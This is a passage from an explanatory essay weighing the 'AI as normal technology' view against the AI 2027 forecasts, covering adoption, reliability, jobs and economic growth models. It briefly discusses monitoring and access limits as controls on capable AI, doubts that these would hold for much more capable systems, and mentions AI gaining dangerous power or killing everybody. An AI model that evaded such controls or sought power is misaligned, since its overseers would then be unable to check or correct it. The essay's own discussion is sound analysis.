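One study found that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But the study estimated that people used AI in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25 per cent more productive, total labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, the range Narayanan gives.

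The AI Futures Project doubts that hours are the right measure, because a short conversation with a chatbot can change an important decision. It also argues that the boldest users, rather than the most careful institutions, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a patient today. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

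Narayanan and Kapoor use a survey by the American Medical Association to argue the opposite. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The gap between 76 and 12 per cent is so large that the surveys must have measured different things or sampled very different doctors. Neither figure shows how often a chatbot's answer changed a patient's treatment, which would matter more than either percentage.

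Early growth in users can also be misleading. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, according to *AI as Normal Technology*. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. That share rose quickly once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so a single improvement in product design can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption.

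A more serious objection is that slow adoption by most users may not matter. In the AI 2027 scenario, the important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few regulations on their internal work and know the technology better than anyone, so slow adoption by other users, such as dentists, would not delay an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. That reply is convincing for a new drug, which needs trials in patients, but less so for software that an AI company builds, tests and uses itself.

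### When 80 per cent isn't enough

Passing a test doesn't make an AI system dependable. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a food delivery app that nobody would keep because it works only 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), points out that the exam tests knowledge of the law far more than the practical skills a lawyer needs.

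Suppose a job takes a person ten minutes and checking an AI system's attempt takes four. If the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the person checks every attempt and redoes one in five, which takes six minutes on average. Raising the success rate to 99 per cent cuts the average only to 4.1 minutes, because the person still checks every attempt. To save the remaining four minutes, the person has to stop checking, and then one job in a hundred goes wrong unnoticed. A marketing team might accept that error rate, but a hospital pharmacy could not. Steady improvement can therefore have little effect on a profession for years, then a large one once its members trust the system enough to stop checking.

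Safety also limits how quickly developers can improve some products. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to show that each version was safe on easy roads before trying it on harder ones. Alexander and his colleagues object that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They attribute the delay to how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and say future systems may learn faster.

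They may be right about learning, but developers also have to show that the car is safe. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. A car that was only as safe as a human driver would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a death (e⁻³). The developer would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that the car was safer than a human driver, however quickly it had learned to drive. Simulations could reduce the distance, but only if regulators trusted them.

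### Intelligence or power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI.

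Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can still keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power, for example by monitoring them and giving each one access only to what its task requires. Alexander and his colleagues expect such controls to work on systems near human level but not on much more capable ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to change.

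Comparing AI with people who use AI could become uninformative if the people add little to what the AI does alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person paired with a computer can do little better than accept its moves. They think most tasks aren't like chess, because people already perform close to the limit that chance and missing information allow. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

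Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why the limit of forecasting should be the current human record. Someone making the same argument in 1980 would have set the limit at the level of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters, whom teams later beat.

The prediction about persuasion will be hard to test. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study in which AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity. But people often give to charity willingly, so success would not show that AI can make anyone act against their own interests. They also admit they haven't decided how much to allow for human weaknesses such as impatience. If an AI system persuades more people only because it never tires of arguing, it isn't clear whether the prediction has failed.

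### Could AI do the work of its own adoption?

AI might be able to redesign a firm around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory, and also write the software that connects it to old systems and train the staff. Alexander and his colleagues think AI is already unusually easy to adopt because people can use it as they would an assistant, without learning a new kind of machine. Because firms already know how to hire people, they could take on a sufficiently capable system much as they would a new employee.

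This is the best argument against the electrification precedent, because it applies to the slowest stages. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Many obstacles would remain, however, because removing some of them requires permission or agreement. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. An AI system could design a replacement, but airlines, unions and Congress would still have to agree on it.

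Even quick adoption of AI may bring little benefit where people compete. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, the lawyers become more productive but the dispute isn't settled any better.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the argument from precedent, because a technology that will eventually carry out its own adoption could look much like an ordinary one in its first years.

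### What both camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps held a workshop to look for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but failed to find any. In their joint statement that November, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, meaning AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor said that their view would have failed in that case.

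Both camps thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029, and AI to be unable to discover new science independently. The benchmark forecast is already coming true. That forecast included even ARC-AGI-3, on which the best standard score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September.

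They also agreed on much of policy. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow the technology. Both oppose letting current AI control critical systems and consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous.

The AI 2027 forecasters still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long AI will remain unreliable. The forecasters think developers will probably fix the remaining flaws within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. They also disagree about whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the outside world, though they admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

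Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is a forecast about capability as well as adoption, so it fits poorly with their advice that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. If AI outdid people at nearly every job in 2035, the forecast would be wrong even if hardly any firms used AI yet.

### What has changed inside firms

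AI companies have begun to treat adoption as a difficult task separate from improving their models. AI as Normal Technology reports that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the machinery maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on personalised advice about applying pesticide. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that the companies are starting to accept that better models may not remove every obstacle to adoption. But if the engineers succeed, they will also speed up adoption.

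Software is the best test, because AI is most capable there and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They say AI mainly shortens the building, and that better models alone won't be enough to automate the deciding and delivering.

Programmers have taken up AI quickly. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62 per cent already used it to help them code. But progress has not sped up as much as coding. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, yet the company has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, although some of the extra code may have been of little use.

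But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold. If AI has not yet reached that threshold, the absence of mass layoffs today is not evidence against the idea. It is also unclear whether people will keep making the decisions, given how well Claude Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's test of research decisions. Their argument is stronger where the person who decides must also be accountable for the result.

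### Who is losing work?

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters instead expect the profession to grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't think the expected growth is due to some identified skill that radiologists have and AI lacks.

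So far the wider job market looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 they cited the American journalist Derek Thompson, who had found unemployment below 5 per cent, average economic growth, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

The clearest sign of harm is among people starting their careers. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. AI may be doing the simple tasks that firms used to give to beginners. Higher interest rates and technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the decline. If AI is the main cause, these workers should keep falling behind as models improve, even after hiring recovers elsewhere.

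Employment is a poor measure of AI's progress, because unemployment could stay low even if AI advanced quickly, provided the economy created new work just as fast. Tawil's map of the jobs debate for the Carnegie Endowment separates the question of when AI will do many tasks reliably from that of how quickly new jobs will appear. It puts Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", who expect reliable AI to take more than ten years.

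### What each view predicted

Much of the evidence fits both views:

| Observation | AI as normal technology | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI quickly saturates benchmarks | Expected | Expected |
| Coding speeds up much more than overall progress at an AI company | Expected | Expected until AI can do all the work |
| Many people use AI, but for few of their working hours | Expected | Compatible before strong AGI |
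| No widespread job losses by 2026 | Expected | Expected |
| OpenAI's revenue more than triples in a year | Not predicted | Expected |

Slow change in the wider economy so far therefore gives little reason to prefer Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although they explained it in more detail. Revenue is more informative. Alexander and his colleagues argued in 2025 that what people pay for AI may be the simplest measure of how much it matters to them, and that this spending was growing at a historic rate.

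OpenAI's unaudited annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a whole year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025.

If they are roughly right, customers were paying OpenAI about a fiftieth of 1 per cent of world output. Both camps can cite that figure, because it is tiny but would exceed a tenth of current world output within six years if revenue tripled every year. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that growth will slow long before then, as AI companies run out of customers who can use AI without reorganising their work.

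## How much economic growth could AI bring?

Estimates of AI's effect on growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to more than 30 per cent a year. The best-known low estimate, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, implies that AI would make the economy about 0.7 per cent more productive over ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30 per cent or more by the end of this decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ten years of 30 per cent growth would make the economy nearly 14 times as large. American growth since 1947 has been about 3 per cent a year, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

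Standard economic models can produce either figure, depending mainly on how many tasks AI can do, whether the proceeds are reinvested in more AI, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall output.

### A small share times a modest saving

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this rule, if a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by those tasks' share of output multiplied by the average saving. Similarly, if flour makes up a tenth of a bakery's costs and the price of flour falls by a fifth, bread becomes 2 per cent cheaper to make.

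| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | Ratings of what language models could help with, from 2023 |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | The average of two early experiments, on writing and customer support |
| Labour's share of the tasks' costs | Just over half | Industry accounts |

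Multiplying the top two rows gives 4.6 per cent of tasks, and multiplying the bottom two gives an average saving of about 14 per cent. The product of these two results is a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A draft that the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in 2024 gave 0.71 per cent. Acemoglu expected GDP to rise by more, 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade. He thought the productivity figure might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, whereas many others depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

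The experiments used systems from early 2023 or before, when the best models could handle only software tasks that take a person a few minutes. The 23 per cent figure is even less suitable because it concerns computer vision. A firm that wants computer vision may have to install cameras and train its own system, but it can start using a language model for the price of a subscription.

Economists who change the inputs get much larger results from the same method. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of 20 per cent over ten years, based on new experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers in which each year of progress in the leading models cut task times by 8 per cent. It leaves out Acemoglu's 23 per cent filter because running a model costs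 very little compared with a professional's wages. Removing that filter alone multiplies his result by more than four.

The definition of an exposed job is itself a choice. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, so it leaves out jobs just below that threshold.

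No choice of inputs can make this method produce explosive growth. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so even if AI did every task for free, the formula would give a gain of about 67 per cent, or 5 per cent a year for a decade. It counts the saved wages only once and leaves out what people do with the savings. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but omits the most important ways it could raise output. The criticism is fair if AI comes to do research or to build more of itself. The calculation is a reasonable, if low, estimate of what the chatbots of 2023 could save on existing work.

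### Workers that money can buy

An economy that doubles its machines without adding people doesn't double its output, because each worker ends up with more equipment than he can use well. A common formula for output Y is:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and A is productivity. Doubling K alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Doubling both K and L doubles output. Savings can buy more machines but not more people, so investment eventually brings smaller gains. AI that could replace any worker would remove this limit, because companies could buy labour too. Output would then grow as fast as companies could reinvest it.

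Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated how fast an economy with digital workers might grow without any new ideas. They used Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, so the hardware for one digital worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow by 30 per cent a year.

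In this model a tenfold rise in the cost of a digital worker cuts growth by a factor of about five (10^0.7):

| FLOP per second for one worker | Hardware cost | Growth when people save 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | $1,500 | 150% a year |
| 10¹⁵ | $15,000 | 30% a year |
| 10¹⁶ | $150,000 | 6% a year |
| 10¹⁷ | $1.5 million | 1.2% a year |

All these speeds are within Carlsmith's preferred range, so the model is consistent with almost any growth rate until we know how efficient such an AI would be. Cheaper chips would help, and if prices halve every two and a half years, hardware costs fall to a tenth in a little over eight years.

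The table leaves out the wearing out of equipment. If the stock of equipment lost 30 per cent of its value each year, people would have to save about 40 per cent of output, as some East Asian countries have done, to reach explosive growth. The table also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and a spot-welding robot cost about $100,000. There would also have to be enough chips to run the digital workers, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million of them.

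### Growth that speeds itself up

So far, growth is fast but steady. It accelerates if the new workers also do research, because an idea can improve every factory at once. Ideas do get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the whole American economy in which doubling research effort still eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. Doubling machines, digital workers and research together therefore raises output by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5.

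Once inputs have doubled and output has grown to two and a half times its earlier level, the next doubling of inputs takes less time. Suppose the first doubling takes three years and research keeps pace. The second would then take 2.4 years and the third 1.9, and infinitely many would fit into 15 years. Limits on land, energy or something else would have to slow growth before then, but the economy could become enormously larger first.

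This feedback works with lower returns to research than the software intelligence explosion requires. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if the ratio of λ to β exceeds 1, but an economy that can also build chips and factories accelerates even with a ratio of 0.32. This acceleration would probably start more slowly, though, since building a chip factory takes years.

In a 2021 report, Davidson similarly argued that growth had accelerated through most of history because extra output supported a larger population, which had more ideas. The link between output and population broke around 1900, as richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore the link, since a richer economy could always make more digital workers. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, and gave it a 30 per cent chance of happening this century if sufficiently advanced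 AI arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They thought regulation might prevent this but probably wouldn't, because governments would be giving up so much wealth and military power.

Epoch AI built this loop into a simulation, *GATE* (2025). Investment buys computing power and research, which determine what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers can do them. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more AI. Users can change the simulation's assumptions so that hardware is harder to improve, rapid construction is more expensive, or investors doubt that AI will succeed.

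GATE's basic version has a planner who knows what AI will be able to do and invests to give people the best possible consumption over time. Real investors have neither that knowledge nor that aim, so GATE is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and uses a fixed list of tasks that AI automates as computing power grows.

### What if half of all work were free?

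In an earlier paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. They drew on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which sectors that improve quickly become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, so overall growth depends increasingly on the slow sectors. In their model, fully automating both research and the production of goods could still cause explosive growth.

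Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express the same idea as "weak links", tasks that production can't do without. They use the formula for complementary inputs that limits AI research when experiments run short. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become free and the output of every other task stays the same, total output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

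If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and the tasks that make up half of GDP become free, output only doubles. Similarly, making half of a journey instantaneous only halves the travel time, because the other half takes as long as before. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by 35 per cent. Making software free, which is about 2 per cent of GDP, would add less than 1 per cent.

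Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger numbers from the same kind of production function, because they let the workers and equipment freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. If half of equally important tasks become free, the other half then get twice the resources:

| Tasks that become free | Resources move? | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | No | 1.35 times | 2 times |
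| Half | Yes | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90 per cent | No | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 90 per cent | Yes | 27 times | 100 times |

Even a hundredfold increase in output isn't necessarily explosive growth. It would take growth of 30 per cent a year over 17 or 18 years, but less than 10 per cent a year over 50. An accountant displaced by AI can't become an electrician overnight, and some displaced workers would leave work altogether. GATE lets users compare two extremes, one in which displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks and one in which they never work again.

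The choice of σ matters as much. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.87, output would grow about a hundredfold if the tasks that make up half of GDP became free, even if nobody changed jobs. But that range measures how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, and this already includes the effect of machines taking over tasks. The elasticity between fixed tasks could well be lower, as Jones and Tonetti assume.

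### A century of machines

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Most of the benefit came from shifting more tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had still improved at the same rate, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

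They then projected this process forward, with automation helping to produce ideas as well as goods. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In this second case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

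These figures are less reliable than their decimal places imply. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution quoted an earlier draft that put the gain by 2060 at 19 per cent. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

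A deeper disagreement is about whether past machines are a good guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI companies largely to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he thinks AI will be more general and will automate work sooner than Jones allows. A combine harvester couldn't do the farm's accounts, so people always had something left to do. HLMI could by definition do every task, so no weak link would depend on people, though energy, land and laws could still limit output.

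Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains come late, after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. He points out that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones accepts that full automation could cause explosive growth, and according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. His argument is strongest for AI that is brilliant at some things and unreliable at others, which describes current systems well.

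### Would the economy give any warning?

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus, a Nobel-winning economist at Yale, tested for signs that an economic singularity was approaching. If computers were becoming good substitutes for everything else, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise towards 100 per cent. Most of his tests found no sign of this. The few trends consistent with a singularity were so slow that it would still be about a century away.

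Jones and Tonetti's data allow a rough update of one test. Capital's share of American income rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, and at that pace it would reach 100 per cent in about 2170. But a straight line is a poor way to forecast an acceleration, and the share could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition.

Growth may be no better as an early sign. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, a future with full automation and one with permanent weak links look the same for 75 years. Growth then explodes in the first and fades in the second. Yudkowsky has said he mainly expects growth to stay at 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everybody, in which case growth figures would give no warning.

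Interest rates might, because they depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that anyone expecting transformative AI soon has little reason to save. If it goes well, they will be rich anyway, and if it kills them, they won't need the money. People would therefore save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates, the rates left after inflation. Economists often write the relationship as:

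r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience (including the yearly risk of death), g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, growth of 2 per cent implies a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies a rate of 31 per cent.

Uncertainty makes the effect on interest rates much smaller. Suppose a bond will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. At a real rate of 1.5 per cent, it costs $640. If an investor sees a 20 per cent chance that by then she will be dead or too rich to care about $1,000, she should pay about $512, which raises the rate only to 2.3 per cent. If she sees a 50 per cent chance, she should pay $320, which raises the rate to 3.9 per cent.

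Thirty-year real interest rates in the United States were about 1.5 per cent when Chow and his colleagues concluded from them that investors didn't expect transformative AI within thirty years. By 2025 the rate was about 2.5 per cent. If nothing else affected rates, that rise would match a new 25 per cent chance of transformation or extinction. But government borrowing, central banks and the money companies raise for data centres also move rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. By the simple argument, rates should have risen if each release made transformative AI seem closer.

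Markets may also be wrong. An investor who expects extinction can't spend the winnings from a bet on it, and one who expects abundance gains little from being slightly richer. Such investors benefit from betting on their view only if others adopt it while the money is still useful. Some might save more to own capital before their wages collapse, which would push interest rates down. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors don't expect transformation soon, but weaker evidence that it won't happen.

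Sarma and colleagues consider capital investment another useful signal, since it shows what informed people will risk their money on. But investing in AI requires an easier forecast than pricing a thirty-year bond. If customers keep buying AI, a company may recover the cost of its chips within a few years, even if national growth doesn't change.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but forecast annual American GDP growth of 2.5 per cent. Typical official and private forecasts are 2 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run.

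The survey also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. In this scenario, AI in 2030 performs at the level of highly competent chief executives, and robots can work in any home faster and more reliably than people. Economists gave it an average chance of 14 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the median growth forecasts in that case:

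| | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Growth of 3.5 per cent a year would make the American economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 per cent. That is a large gain, but the country grew at a similar rate, about 4 per cent a year, during its post-war boom. The experts also expected 55 per cent of adults to still be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 per cent today.

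These answers are cautious for such an extreme scenario. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation has growth above 6 per cent by 2030, even with its weak links. The respondents may expect regulation and slow adoption to matter more than they do in the simulation, or they may have started from familiar growth rates and adjusted too little. Karger and his colleagues found that experts disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.
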